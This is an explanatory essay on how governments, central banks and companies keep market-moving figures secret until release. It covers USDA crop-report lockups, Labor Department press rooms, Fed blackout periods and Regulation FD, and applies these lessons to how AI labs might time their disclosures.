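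The department removed Holmes, whom the Secretary of Agriculture called a "scoundrel" in a letter to President Theodore Roosevelt that July (Wilson, 1905, *Letter from James Wilson to Theodore Roosevelt*). Investigators cleared Hyde, who resigned anyway. Prosecutors had little law to apply. A grand jury issued 11 indictments, the case was in the courts for several years, and Holmes eventually paid a $5,000 fine, a small part of what he and Van Riper had reportedly made.

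Besides leaking the reports, Holmes manipulated them, especially those on cotton, to suit his trades, according to the 1969 history. A lockup doesn't prevent manipulation by the person who sets the estimates, but sharing the decision among several people helps. Willet Hays, the assistant secretary who ran the bureau after Hyde left, knew he was not a statistician, so he asked two section heads and two field agents to settle the estimates with him. This group became the Crop Reporting Board, and its successor still makes the final estimates.

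The leak came to light because an insider lost money and complained. If nobody had revised the June figures, Holmes might have kept signalling from inside a locked room for years. A long period without a scandal is therefore weak evidence that a lockup works.

### Inside a modern lockup

The modern procedure depends on assembling the national number as late as possible. The National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS), the USDA agency that now does this work, telephones farmers about their expected yields and sends field workers to measure plants at randomly chosen sites. Its state offices turn the results into state estimates, encrypt them and send them to Washington, where they stay encrypted until staff have sealed the lockup area. Bernard watched the process for Farm Journal in 2007 and reports in *Under Lock And Key* that Carol House, who chaired the board at the time, said all the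 information comes together only after the doors close.

NASS's *Questions and Answers about Statistical Reporting Procedures* describes how the lockup area is sealed. An officer stands at the only entrance, the doors are locked and alarmed, and staff switch off every telephone and internet connection. Tamper-resistant seals hold opaque shades shut over the windows. In 2007 the shades ran in metal tracks with bars inside them, and only the person who had fastened a shade could open it. Everyone who enters leaves their phone outside and signs an agreement, and equipment monitors for wireless signals throughout. An Indiana farmer who visited in August 2024 told AgriNews that he put his phone in a locker, went through a metal detector and a pair of doors, and found people who had worked all night.

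According to NASS's *Security Pledge*, a person may leave the lockup before the release only in an extreme emergency, and an armed guard must stay with them until the release. When the department renovated the area, it replaced the deadbolts with electronic locks so that people inside could break out in a life-threatening emergency.

In 2007, work on a report due out at 8:30 a.m. began around midnight. Each board member first studied the data alone at a separate computer and came to a recommendation. House then led a discussion until they agreed on a national figure. They started with the national number because it rests on the largest sample, then adjusted the state figures to fit it. The report went to a print shop inside the lockup. On another floor of the same sealed area, a second USDA body, the World Agricultural Outlook Board, used the new production figures to finish its monthly estimates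 of how much of each crop the world will grow, use and store.

The Secretary of Agriculture came in half an hour before the release, signed the report and only then heard what was in it. Because the signature comes first, the Secretary cannot make approval depend on a more convenient number. NASS states that it never changes a report as a result of the briefing. House told Bernard that the Secretary was the first political official to see any of the report. Even the head of NASS, a career civil servant, did not get the figures in advance.

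At the scheduled minute, the department reconnects the communication lines and releases the report. NASS publishes a calendar of release dates well ahead, before anyone knows what the reports will show. If officials set the date after seeing the numbers, traders could draw conclusions from a delay.

NASS uses lockups only for reports on crops and livestock that trade on commodity markets. It publishes hundreds of reports a year, and most get lighter protection. All its staff sign a confidentiality form every year, and violations carry penalties of up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

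A lockup protects a number only in the last few hours before release. Staff in a state office know their state's estimate days earlier, which is probably worth something to a trader if the crop grows mostly in a few states. Private forecasters can also legally survey fields and come close to the official number. Bernard noted that rumours of leaks still circulated in 2007, 102 years after Holmes's leak. The method suits a number that staff can assemble overnight from separate pieces, whereas an AI lab's employees may watch a model's abilities emerge over weeks.

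### Why the department stopped letting reporters in early

For decades the department also let journalists into the sealed area. They surrendered their phones, read the report, wrote their stories and sent them when the report was released. By 2018 six news services took part, including Bloomberg, Dow Jones and Reuters. They received the report at 10:30 a.m. for release at noon.

Nobody in the lockup could send anything out before noon, so the early access did not give them time to trade before the release. But it gave the news services 90 minutes to arrange the figures in a form that their clients' computers could use, and several had high-speed lines running into the building. At noon the data went straight down those lines, about two seconds before the department's own web page showed the report to everyone else.

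In July 2018 the department announced that, from 1 August, reporters would get the reports at the same time as the public. USDA (2018) described trades worth millions of dollars in the one or two seconds after noon, which could not have come from people reading its website. It inferred that traders were paying the news services for speed. The department had sought help with the analysis from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, but its announcement gave no figures beyond "millions". The Secretary, Sonny Perdue, described the head start as "a few microseconds", roughly a millionth of a two-second gap.

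The news services replied that the change would make matters worse for ordinary readers. DTN, a farm news service that had used the lockup for a decade, made this case in *USDA Ends Report Access for Media*. Its first summary usually reached subscribers before 12:01. Without early access, its reporters would have to start reading dozens of pages of tables at noon, while firms with software to download and parse them would finish almost at once. DTN's editor, Greg Horstmeier, thought such a firm could gain 10, 15 or even 30 minutes on the average reader. Officials answered that smaller traders and farm groups had complained about the old system, and that the department did not plan to buy technology to remove the two-second delay. They also cited the cost of the press room but gave no figure.

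The department and DTN were each right about a different group. Farmers could not trade within two seconds of noon under either system, so the old one mainly hurt fast traders who had not paid for a news feed. Ending it reduced that disadvantage but made farmers wait longer for an explanation of the numbers. How much the longer wait hurts farmers depends on whether they trade during it, and neither side offered evidence on that.

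### What two seconds are worth

The University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index, a monthly measure of American households' confidence, provides an unusually clean test. From 2007 to June 2013, a small group of high-speed traders paid to receive it two seconds before its wider release.

In *Early peek advantage?*, Hu, Pan and Wang (2017) found that trading concentrated in those two seconds and that prices finished adjusting in less than 200 milliseconds, a tenth of the head start. They also tested whether the early sale caused the fast adjustment, and concluded that it did. On this evidence the arrangement looks fairly harmless to the general public, since investors who traded after the early group got fully adjusted prices.

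But Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Tiered Information Disclosure*, found that traders in individual Nasdaq shares who accepted existing offers during the two seconds of early access made substantial profits. Those profits came from whoever had posted the offers and not yet withdrawn them. Dealers who expect to lose money this way tend to charge everyone a little more for trading, so the public may pay indirectly. The two findings are compatible, because prices can become accurate very quickly while a few buyers of early access collect most of the gain.

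This suggests that the department was right to worry about the slow web page for its crop reports. If prices can adjust to a sentiment index in a fifth of a second, two seconds is long enough for computers to trade on a crop report's main figures several times over.

### The Labor Department's press room

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the Labor Department, publishes the jobs report and the consumer price index, which move markets far larger than the corn market. From the mid-1980s, reporters could study these reports in a locked room, usually for 30 minutes before the release.

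In 2012 the FBI, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Labor Department's inspector general investigated possible leaks over the previous four years. Sandia National Laboratories, which the department had hired to study the risk, thought any leak had most likely come from someone hacking into the department's computers, not from the press room, according to CKPG Today's *Labor Department limits news outlets’ use of embargoed data*. The department still tightened the press room's rules in 2011 and 2012. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a group that defends journalists' legal rights, described one version of the planned rules, in which news organisations would remove all their equipment and use the department's computers.

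In 2014 the inspector general reported that several news organisations used their time in the lockup to load the data into feeds for automated trading, which they sold to traders. The feeds reached clients before the public could download the same figures, and some of the organisations advertised this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Announcing Discontinuation of the DOL Lock-Up Facility* (2020) notes that in May 2020 the Associated Press was still offering "the lowest-latency delivery", meaning the shortest delay, from Washington lockups.

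The bureau first planned to keep the lockup but remove the computers. Under rules announced in January 2020, reporters would get paper copies and a briefing, take notes by hand, and have to leave the room to file their stories. Lawyers for five news organisations called the plan unconstitutional. They argued that traders write their algorithms long before a release, so slowing down reporters would only widen the traders' lead (Reuters' *News organizations ask U.S. Labor Department to keep computers in data 'lockups'* (2020)). The bureau postponed the change twice. The pandemic then closed the lockup room on 20 March. In May the commissioner announced, in letters published by the Department of Labor (2020), that the closure would become permanent on 3 June.

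The closure became an accidental experiment when the jobs reports of 3 April and 8 May went out with no lockup. The website handled the traffic, and news stories appeared only slightly later than in March, when reporters had been in the room. At least one appeared earlier. But the bureau was judging its own decision, and it compared just two releases with one. A jobs report also has two or three headline numbers that a journalist can put into a story within minutes, which is much harder to do with dozens of pages of crop tables. The Labor Department's result therefore doesn't show that DTN's complaint was wrong.

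The bureau conceded that some high-frequency traders might keep an advantage because they download faster, but argued that the government would no longer be helping them.

### Who sees economic figures early, and who must stay silent

The rules for both departments come from Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, which covers the main federal economic indicators. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, the government wrote the first version after critics attacked the Nixon administration in 1971 for how it had publicly described unemployment figures when they were released. Most of the current text comes from the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985). The directive requires agencies to do the following.

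- Publish a calendar of release dates and times for the coming year, and depart from it only in special, unforeseen circumstances, with an explanation.
- Release monthly and quarterly figures within 22 working days of the end of the period they describe. A shorter gap leaves less time for leaks.
- Give the President the figures as soon as they are ready, through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers.
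- Give others early access only if they know and accept the security conditions, and give it under embargo no more than 30 minutes ahead.
- Announce planned changes in method at least three reports in advance for monthly and quarterly figures.
- Improve a preliminary estimate, or hold it back, if later revisions turn out to be large compared with the usual change from one period to the next.

USDA gave reporters 90 minutes, three times the normal limit, presumably under one of the exceptions that the directive allows.

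The directive also restricts what the rest of the executive branch can say after a release. Under the 1985 text, only the agency's own technical staff could discuss the figures publicly in the first hour. In February 2024 the Biden administration cut that to 30 minutes and changed nothing else, according to Justia's *Executive Office of the President February 15, 2024* (2024). The White House argued that news moves faster than it did in the 1970s. Officials found that stories on selected indicators generally appeared within ten minutes of a release and always within 31 minutes, according to Axios' *White House cuts gag rule on economic data to 30 minutes* (2024). Some firms that responded to the proposal worried that the shorter restriction would confuse markets or the media.

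COPAFS, an association of statisticians, had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same speed in 2019, when the Trump administration was considering a change. Its *Comments on Federal Register Notice FR Doc. 2019-07172 Filed 4-10-19* argued that officials' silence after a release matters more now that politicians can reach the public without going through journalists. Readers can find several independent accounts within half an hour, which supports the White House's view, but a president's post may reach many more people than any of them, so the statisticians' worry is reasonable.

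The weakest point in the directive is the President's early copy. Newsday reported in January 2026 that White House economic officials receive the jobs report on Thursday afternoon, sign confidentiality agreements and write a summary for the President, and that the public gets the report on Friday morning. That month President Trump posted a graphic from the summary on Thursday night, showing how many jobs businesses had added since the previous January. "When people give me things, I post them," he told reporters. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, said that early disclosure can in principle lead to fines or jail, but that earlier offenders had usually got off lightly. The bureau itself released inflation and jobs data at the wrong times in 2024, and an inspector general's report found that it still needed better safeguards (Revell (2026), in *BLS took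 steps to fix data release failures*).

The table sets out how long each group had.

| Figures | Who saw them early | Head start | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop reports | Secretary of Agriculture, inside the lockup | About 30 minutes in 2007 | Continues, "just prior to release" |
| Crop reports | Six news services, inside the lockup | About 90 minutes | Ended August 2018 |
| Jobs and inflation data | Reporters, inside a locked room | Usually 30 minutes | Ended June 2020 |
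| Jobs report | White House economic officials, at liberty | From the previous afternoon | In use in January 2026 |
| Michigan sentiment index | Paying high-speed traders, at liberty | Two seconds | Ended mid-2013 |

The government has tightened access most for reporters, although they were physically unable to pass anything on before the release. The people who get the number earliest have it overnight and are not confined during that time.

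### With markets open or closed

An agency that releases a figure while markets are closed gives everyone time to read it before anyone can trade. In 1905, cotton reports came out at noon, when the commodity markets stopped trading for an hour on report days. A century later, crop reports came out at 8:30 a.m. Eastern time, during a break in grain trading.

That break disappeared in May 2012, when the main American grain exchange extended its electronic trading day to 21 hours. USDA could no longer publish in the morning while the market was closed. In January 2013, it moved its major reports to noon, in the middle of the trading day, so that people who traded on them immediately would do so when the market had as many buyers and sellers as possible.

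Releasing a report while the market is open hurts some traders. Dealers know exactly when the report is due and don't want to be caught with old prices, so just before noon they are likely to widen the gap between their buying and selling prices or withdraw offers. Someone who trades in those minutes for ordinary reasons, such as a farmer selling part of a harvest, gets a worse price. Once the report is out, a computer may fill someone's standing order at a price that stopped being fair a fraction of a second earlier.

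Comparing the years before and after the move makes it hard to tell whether the move made crop prices more volatile. The last year of morning releases was 2012, when a severe drought in the Midwest made crop estimates unusually uncertain and prices unusually sensitive to them. A simple comparison therefore mixes the effect of the new release time with the effect of the drought ending.

Companies usually publish quarterly earnings after the New York markets close at 4 p.m. or before they open at 9:30 a.m., and hold a call with analysts in between. Investors can read the accounts and hear questions answered before the main session, and the opening auction then sets a single price from everyone's orders. Few people trade outside normal hours, so a small order can move the price a long way, and the first reaction to an earnings report is sometimes wrong.

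Whether to release news while markets are open depends partly on how long it takes to understand. Releasing a single number such as the sentiment index during trading does little harm, since computers price it in well under a second and further analysis adds little. A long document with several surprises benefits more from a pause in trading. Such pauses are getting harder to find because stock index and grain futures now trade for most of the day and night.

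### What trading before a release can show

If a number has leaked, somebody will probably trade on it before it comes out. Economists have looked for this in two ways.

One way to check for leaks is to see whether prices drift in the right direction before a release. Stock index and government bond futures start drifting that way about 30 minutes before some US economic releases, and this early drift makes up about 40% of the total price adjustment on average. The drift does not require a leak, although the timing looks suspicious because reporters also used to spend half an hour in the Labor Department's locked room. *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) describes a forecast built only from information that was public before the announcement. Its results suggest that skilled use of public data could plausibly explain why traders are right in advance.

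Bernile, Hu and Tang (2016), in *Can information be locked up?*, used a sharper test. They examined orders for the E-mini, a heavily traded S&P 500 futures contract, while news agencies held Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions under embargo. They compared the order imbalance, the gap between buying and selling, with its normal level. During the embargoes, the abnormal imbalance leaned in the direction of the surprise that the Fed was about to announce, and it helped to predict the market's reaction.

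An earlier version of the paper (2014) estimated that informed traders made between $4.5 million and $210.5 million in total across all the markets and surprise announcements in the study. The top of that range is 47 times the bottom, so the estimate shows little more than that the trades could have been profitable enough to be worth making.

The timing of the trades makes a leak during the embargo more likely than clever forecasting. Bernile and colleagues found no sign of informed trading just before the embargoes began, and a trader who had worked out the Fed's decision from public data would have had no particular reason to wait until reporters received it. Some forecasters may, however, prefer to trade close to the announcement.

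They also found no evidence of informed trading during the lockups before data on jobs, producer prices and economic growth, the kind of lockups that the Labor Department later abolished. This does not contradict the inspector general's complaint, which concerned the seconds after release, while the test looked at the minutes before it. The result suggests that a locked room with its communication lines cut kept the numbers secret, at least well enough that no trading on them showed up in the market as a whole.

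Order data like this can't show who traded. The Fed result is consistent with a leak by a reporter, other news agency staff, an official or someone reading their messages. A careful insider who traded small amounts, or traded in a related market that the economists did not examine, would not be visible in the data. Only the individual account records held by exchanges and regulators can connect a trade to a person who had the number. Investigators in 1905 did not need such records because Van Riper had put his complaint in a telegram.

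## How do central banks decide when to speak and when to stay silent?

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, controls when its officials may talk. Statisticians can keep a crop figure secret by locking themselves in for a night, but that would not work for interest rates, because the people who set them spend the preceding weeks giving speeches, taking questions and meeting bankers. The Fed's rate-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), has eight regular meetings a year, with the same sequence of silences and announcements around each one.

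### One meeting from start to finish

The timetable for the December 2026 meeting comes from the Federal Reserve's *December 2026* calendar and the Atlanta Fed's *Blackout Periods*. All times are Eastern.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Saturday 28 November, 12:00 a.m. | Blackout begins |
| 8–9 December | The committee meets |
| Wednesday 9 December, 2:00 p.m. | Statement with the decision and the vote, plus quarterly forecasts |
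| Wednesday 9 December, 2:30 p.m. | The chair's press conference |
| Thursday 10 December, 11:59 p.m. | Blackout ends |
| Wednesday 30 December, 2:00 p.m. | Minutes |

As with crop reports, the Fed sets its meeting dates too early for the timing to be a clue to what it will announce. It published its tentative 2027 schedule on 5 September 2025, more than 16 months before the first meeting (*Federal Open Market Committee announces its tentative meeting schedule for 2027*, 2025).

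The Federal Reserve's blackout period is meant to keep officials from sending markets unintended signals. Up to nineteen officials take part in its rate-setting meetings, and in the days before a vote traders might take a single adjective from any of them as a hint. Under the staff rules of the Federal Reserve (2011), which the rate-setting committee reaffirmed in January 2026, the blackout starts at midnight on the second Saturday before a meeting and lasts until the end of the day after it. It covers 13 days per meeting, or 104 days a year.

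The Fed restricts only some communication around a policy meeting. Staff who know the most restricted information about the meeting may not give the public any view or analysis of monetary policy. Other staff may repeat only what the Fed has already cleared and made widely available. The Fed still publishes its regular data series, and staff may answer technical questions about them. If a release involves judgement, the chair or the president of a regional Fed bank must approve it in writing. Staff may also keep exchanging views with the Treasury and foreign central banks, as long as they don't pass on confidential committee information.

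In its committee rulebook, the Federal Reserve (2026) also tells staff with restricted knowledge not to order any purchase or sale of securities during the blackout. Anyone with access to confidential committee information should never bet on the committee's decisions, and the rule explicitly includes prediction markets. Senior officials must give 45 days' notice of each trade. That is roughly the gap between two meetings, so they usually have to commit to a trade before the next decision takes shape.

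After the meeting, the committee releases information in increasing detail. It announces its decision at a fixed time, in a statement that takes a minute to read, and the chair takes questions half an hour later. Three weeks after that, the committee publishes minutes describing how the members argued. Investors get the information they most need first, and the committee has time to write an accurate account of its disagreements, but that account stays secret for three more weeks.

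### What changed in 2026

Kevin Warsh, who became Federal Reserve chair in May 2026, thinks markets rely too much on the Fed's forward guidance, meaning its hints about future rate moves. At his first meeting, in June, the committee cut its statement to 132 words, from 341 in April (Rugaber 2026, *New Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s decision to drop forward guidance*). Warsh also declined to submit a personal projection of interest rates, although the other participants submitted theirs (Saphir 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*).

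The Fed has kept to its timetable so far. In June, Warsh would not commit to holding a press conference after every meeting, but he held one in October, and the Fed's calendar lists another for 9 December. The Fed published the minutes of the October meeting on 18 November, three weeks after the decision, as usual.

In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh announced that one meeting in 2027 would deal only with long-term strategy, with no vote on rates expected, and that 2028 would probably have two such meetings. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Sets Seven Rate Votes for 2027, Reserves October for Strategy* (2026), the strategy meeting is on 26–27 October 2027 and the last rate decision of that year is on 16–17 November, three weeks earlier than planned. Changing a date a year ahead does little harm because it doesn't reveal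 what the committee will decide.

The Fed's blackout calendar disappeared from its website between 1 and 16 November and was still missing on the 26th, according to *The Curious Case of the Vanished FOMC Blackout Schedule* (Cloud Y, 2026). Cloud Y also asks whether a meeting without a vote needs a blackout. As written, the staff rules cover every regularly scheduled meeting, so the October 2027 meeting would have a blackout unless the committee amends them.

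It is too early to measure the effect of a quieter Fed. George Pearkes, a strategist quoted in *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026), thinks guidance has held down volatility and that mortgage rates might end up a quarter of a point higher without it. Gerlach (2026), in *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?*, expects that with fewer rate meetings, each one will matter more and the speeches in between will have more influence, which is the opposite of what Warsh wants. There are early signs of this. Sahm (2026), in *Interrogating confusion at the Fed*, advised readers in August to rely on the minutes and ignore the press conference. By November the advice was to follow John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, for the committee's view. If the official documents contain less, investors will look for an official who seems to speak for the rest, and blackout periods silence that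 official for only a quarter of the year.

### When the timing is itself news

Before 1994 the Fed did not announce its rate decisions, and investors worked them out from its dealings in the bond market over the following days. On 4 February 1994 the Fed issued its first statement, announcing its first rate increase in five years, and the Dow Jones index fell 2.4% that day.

The committee can still act between scheduled meetings, and then investors learn something from the timing itself. On 3 January 2001 it cut rates by half a percentage point without warning, and the S&P 500 rose 5%. On 3 March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, it made a surprise cut of the same size, and the index fell 2.8%. Investors in 2001 seem to have welcomed the help. In 2020 many probably concluded that the Fed was more worried than they were, although alarming news about the virus was also arriving by the hour. A cut at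 a scheduled meeting would not have made investors wonder what the Fed knew.

Gerlach points out that fewer rate meetings make emergency moves more likely, because the economy has more time to change between decisions. The Fed could reduce the need for such moves by changing rates at a strategy meeting if it had to, but traders would then have to treat those meetings as possible rate decisions too.

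### Does the silence hold?

*The Pre-FOMC Announcement Drift* (Lucca and Moench, 2015) reports that the S&P 500 rose by an average of 0.49% in the 24 hours before scheduled Fed announcements between September 1994 and March 2011, and did not give back the gain afterwards. These 24-hour periods, eight a year, accounted for about 80% of the return on US shares above Treasury bills. Lucca and Moench found no such rise before other major economic news.

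Leaks don't readily explain why the drift was upward on average, since a leak should push prices down before bad news as well as up before good news. Investors may instead want a higher return for holding shares through a risky event. A paper quoted in Quantpedia's *FOMC Equity Drift Occurs in Periods of High Uncertainty* found an average rise of 1.09% when implied volatility (the size of price swings that option prices suggest) was above its earlier median, and 0.097% when it was below. This fits the risk explanation but doesn't rule out leaks, since inside knowledge is also worth most when everyone else is uncertain.

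The pattern has not lasted. In an update, Lucca and Moench (2018), in *The Pre-FOMC Announcement Drift*, found that large gains continued only at meetings followed by a press conference. Kurov, Wolfe and Gilbert (2018), in *The Disappearing Pre-FOMC Announcement Drift*, extended the data to December 2019 and found that the drift had essentially disappeared after 2015. Traders may have eliminated it by trading on it, or the Fed may have become easier to predict.

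In *Stock Returns over the FOMC Cycle*, Cieslak, Morse and Vissing-Jorgensen (2019) found that from 1994 to 2016 US shares earned their entire return above Treasury bills in weeks 0, 2, 4 and 6, counted from each FOMC meeting. The Fed governors' internal meetings between FOMC meetings also tended to fall in even weeks. The economists argue that news from inside the Fed reached investors through officials' informal contacts with the media and the financial industry.

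That is better evidence of leaks than the 24-hour drift, because it comes with a mechanism that they could check against the dates of internal meetings and emergency rate changes. But nobody observed the conversations. A search for patterns in two decades of returns will also turn up some by chance, and the sample ends about when the 24-hour drift faded.

### Two leaks with names attached

On 3 October 2012 Medley Global Advisors, a firm that sold policy research to investors, sent clients a note on the FOMC's September meeting. The note contained details that the Fed was not due to publish until it released the minutes the next day. It also predicted further bond purchases in December, which the Fed later announced. An internal inquiry did not find the source. The leak became public in December 2014, when the news organisation ProPublica reported it, and members of Congress, the Fed's inspector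 general and federal prosecutors looked into it.

In April 2017 Jeffrey Lacker, the president of the Richmond Fed, resigned and admitted speaking to a Medley analyst the day before the firm published a note containing confidential Fed details. The analyst already had confidential details during their conversation, and Lacker did not refuse to comment, which the analyst could have taken as confirmation. Lacker had also left this out when the Fed first investigated. Prosecutors charged no one, and the public still doesn't know who gave the analyst the details.

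The blackout did not cover the call, which took place between meetings. Even under today's rule, the next blackout would not have begun until 13 October. The leak came during the three-week gap between the decision and the release of the minutes. The staff policy of June 2011 already barred disclosure of confidential committee information and listed private meetings with a firm's selected clients as something to avoid.

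The European Central Bank (ECB) made a different mistake by telling some investors market-moving news before the public. On the evening of 18 May 2015 Benoît Cœuré, a member of its executive board, told a closed-door audience in London, which included hedge fund managers, that the ECB would buy somewhat more bonds in May and June because trading thins out over the summer. The ECB had meant to publish the text of his speech that evening but, because of what it called a procedural error, did so only the next morning. The euro then fell by more than 1% against the dollar.

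The ECB wanted everyone to know, but Cœuré's audience heard first, and currency markets trade through the night. That October the ECB published principles for its board members' outside contacts, and the members began to publish their diaries. A published diary would not have stopped Cœuré from telling one audience first, but it lets outsiders see afterwards who could have heard something early.

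### Can an honest figure do harm?

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, asked whether publishing a figure could make things worse even when nobody learns it before anyone else. In their model, each investor wants to estimate some true value, such as the strength of the economy, and to be close to other investors' estimates. Each has a private estimate, and all see one public figure.

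A published figure gives investors evidence about the truth and helps them predict what everyone else will do, because everyone else has seen it too. Investors therefore rely on it more than its accuracy justifies, and if it is wrong, they all err in the same direction.

Let $r$, between 0 and 1, be how much an investor cares about matching the others. Let $\alpha$ be the precision of the public figure and $\beta$ that of a private estimate, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. An investor who cared only about accuracy would give the public figure the first of these weights. In the model's equilibrium investors give it the second:

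$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-r)\beta}$$

Suppose $r = 0.75$ and private estimates have an error variance of 1. With no public figure, the average squared error is also 1.

| Error variance of the public figure | Weight for accuracy alone | Weight investors give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
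| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 94% | 0.22 |

In the first row, investors put a third of their weight on a very noisy number, and their estimates are less accurate than if nobody had published it. Publication makes no difference in the second row and improves their estimates in the rows below.

Svensson (2006) replied, in a comment on the paper, that the harmful cases are unusual. Making a public figure more precise increases the error only if

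$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} < (2r-1)(1-r)$$

The right-hand side peaks at 1/8, when $r = 0.75$. So the published figure would have to be less than an eighth as precise as one investor's private estimate, and investors would have to care more about matching each other than about being right. A central bank with hundreds of economists rarely publishes figures that imprecise.

The condition for harm is looser, however, when a bank is choosing between publishing a poor figure and staying silent. In the same model, publishing is worse than silence whenever $\alpha/\beta < 2r-1$. In the example, that covers any public figure less than half as precise as a private estimate, a range four times as wide as Svensson's one-eighth. But a figure at least as precise as a private estimate is always worth publishing. Morris and Shin, with Hui Tong, defended their conclusion in a reply that year.

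Woodford (2005) had raised a different objection, that the result depends on assuming society gains nothing when people coordinate. If firms benefit from coordinating their prices or plans, publication looks much better. For share traders, though, the assumption seems about right, since the public gains little when traders guess each other's trades.

Svensson's argument is convincing for a central bank's inflation forecast but less so for AI results. Precision in the model means how closely a figure tracks what investors are trying to estimate, and an exact test score can be very weak evidence about profits. DeepSeek's training cost was a poor guide to how many chips the world would buy, but traders in January 2025 still had good reason to act on it if they expected other traders to do the same.

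### What an AI lab could copy

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its pretraining record, a history of how well its base models predict text. Nvidia had fallen 14% two days before, so an investor might wonder whether OpenAI chose that moment to reassure the market. If OpenAI had announced the date the previous year, the investor would have no reason to suspect this.

A series like this suits a calendar better than most AI results. OpenAI could update it every quarter while US markets are closed, and nobody outside would need the results sooner to fix anything. It would have to publish dull or disappointing quarters too, because a missed date would alarm people. It would also need a cut-off rule, for example that each update includes every large training run that finished at least 30 days earlier. Otherwise, it could delay an awkward result until the next quarter and still publish on schedule.

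The blackout transfers less well to AI labs. The committee votes and announces its decision on the same day, so the final decision is secret only for hours, even if officials' views have been forming for weeks. Engineers, however, watch a training run for months, so a thirteen-day blackout would start too late. If a lab instead went silent whenever a run looked unusually good, outsiders would learn of the good results from the silence. A lab would do better to fix its blackout dates in advance and keep them regardless of results.

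Two details of the Fed's rule are worth copying anyway. Staff can explain published data but not discuss what comes next. For a lab, that would mean answering questions about the last model without posting hints about the next one. Fed staff can also keep talking to other parts of the government. A lab would need to go further and exempt all safety warnings, since a rule meant to protect share prices could otherwise keep a worried researcher quiet for weeks.

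Minutes might be the most useful practice to borrow. A lab that delays or cancels a model could announce the decision at once and promise to publish a fuller record at a stated day and hour three weeks later, including any disagreement among the people who decided. The Medley case shows that details can leak in the meantime, so the lab would have to limit the draft to a few people and log who opened it.

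Dangerous-capability findings, software flaws and safety incidents cannot wait for a quarterly date. A lab that publishes one off schedule is like the Fed in March 2020, when its unscheduled action signaled urgency to investors. That signal would be stronger if labs released everything else on regular dates. Officials would know to read an unscheduled notice first, but so would traders, and a lab might hesitate to send one over a finding it was unsure about.

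## When must an AI company disclose a result, and to whom?

Under US federal law, a listed company can usually keep an important fact to itself until its next required filing, but it may not tell favoured investors first, and what it does publish must not mislead. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, wrote most of these rules with earnings, mergers and new products in mind, so lawyers at an AI lab have to work out how they apply to a test score or a postponed training run.

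### Regulation FD, clause by clause

In the 1990s, companies often told analysts and large investors about their results early. The SEC responded in August 2000 with Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), adopted in its release *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading*. The main clause, in eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, requires a company that gives material nonpublic information about itself or its securities to certain people outside it to publish the same information.

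The rule applies to issuers, meaning companies that have registered a class of securities with the SEC or must file reports with it. Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are issuers, but OpenAI is not because it has no public shares. Most foreign companies with American listings are exempt.

The SEC's *Regulation FD* (2000) covers only senior officials, such as directors, executives and press officers, and anyone else who regularly talks to investors on the company's behalf. An engineer who tells a friend at a hedge fund about a training run is breaching the company's trust and isn't speaking on its behalf, so the company has no duty to publish under this rule. The engineer may still have broken insider-trading law.

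The rule names four groups of recipients:

- brokers and dealers, and people associated with them
- investment advisers and large institutional managers, and people associated with them
- investment companies, including hedge funds, and their affiliates
- the company's own shareholders, if the company could reasonably foresee that they would trade on the information.

The deadline for publishing depends on what the speaker knew. If the speaker knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the information was both material and nonpublic, the disclosure is intentional and the company must publish the information at the same time. A planned private briefing for a fund on an unreleased model's scores therefore breaks the rule unless the company publishes the scores simultaneously.

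If a company accidentally reveals a result, it must publish it as soon as reasonably practicable after a senior official learns of the slip. The outer limit is 24 hours after that or the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. Suppose an executive lets a score slip at a private dinner with fund managers. If the company's top lawyer finds out at 11 a.m. on a Wednesday, the deadline is 11 a.m. on Thursday. If the lawyer finds out at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the company has until 9:30 a.m. on Monday.

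Companies may share information privately with people who owe them a duty of trust, such as lawyers, bankers and accountants, and with anyone who expressly agrees to keep it confidential. Most communications in a registered share offering are also exempt. The confidentiality exception requires only a promise of confidentiality, so a careful lab would also ask for a promise not to trade.

A company can disclose information just by saying that nothing has changed. SEC staff advise that a company may privately confirm its own public forecast only if the confirmation adds nothing material, which depends partly on how much time has passed since the forecast. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay training its next model until January, and longer if safety work went badly. Privately confirming the January date to a fund manager in early December would add little, but confirming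 it in the last week of December could add a lot.

The SEC enforces Regulation FD, and shareholders cannot sue for fraud over a breach of it alone. Penalties have been small by the standards of large companies. AT&T paid $6.25 million in 2022 because its executives had called about 20 analyst firms to get them to lower their revenue forecasts.

### Who falls outside the rule

The SEC first proposed that Regulation FD cover disclosure to anyone outside the company, but the final rule covers only disclosure to people likely to trade or to advise those who do. It therefore doesn't cover disclosure to most people who see AI results early.

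| Recipient | Does Regulation FD apply? |
|---|---|
| Journalist under embargo | No. The press is not on the list. |
| Government tester | No. |
| Non-profit evaluator such as METR | No. |
| Software maker warned of a flaw in its product | No, unless it holds the lab's shares and might trade them. |
| Rival lab | No, with the same exception. |
| Ordinary customer trying a new model | Usually not. |
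| Bank trying a new model | Probably, if staff of its brokerage arm hear the result. A confidentiality agreement solves this. |
| AI commentator who also manages a fund | Yes, if the fund is large enough or the commentator is an investment adviser. |
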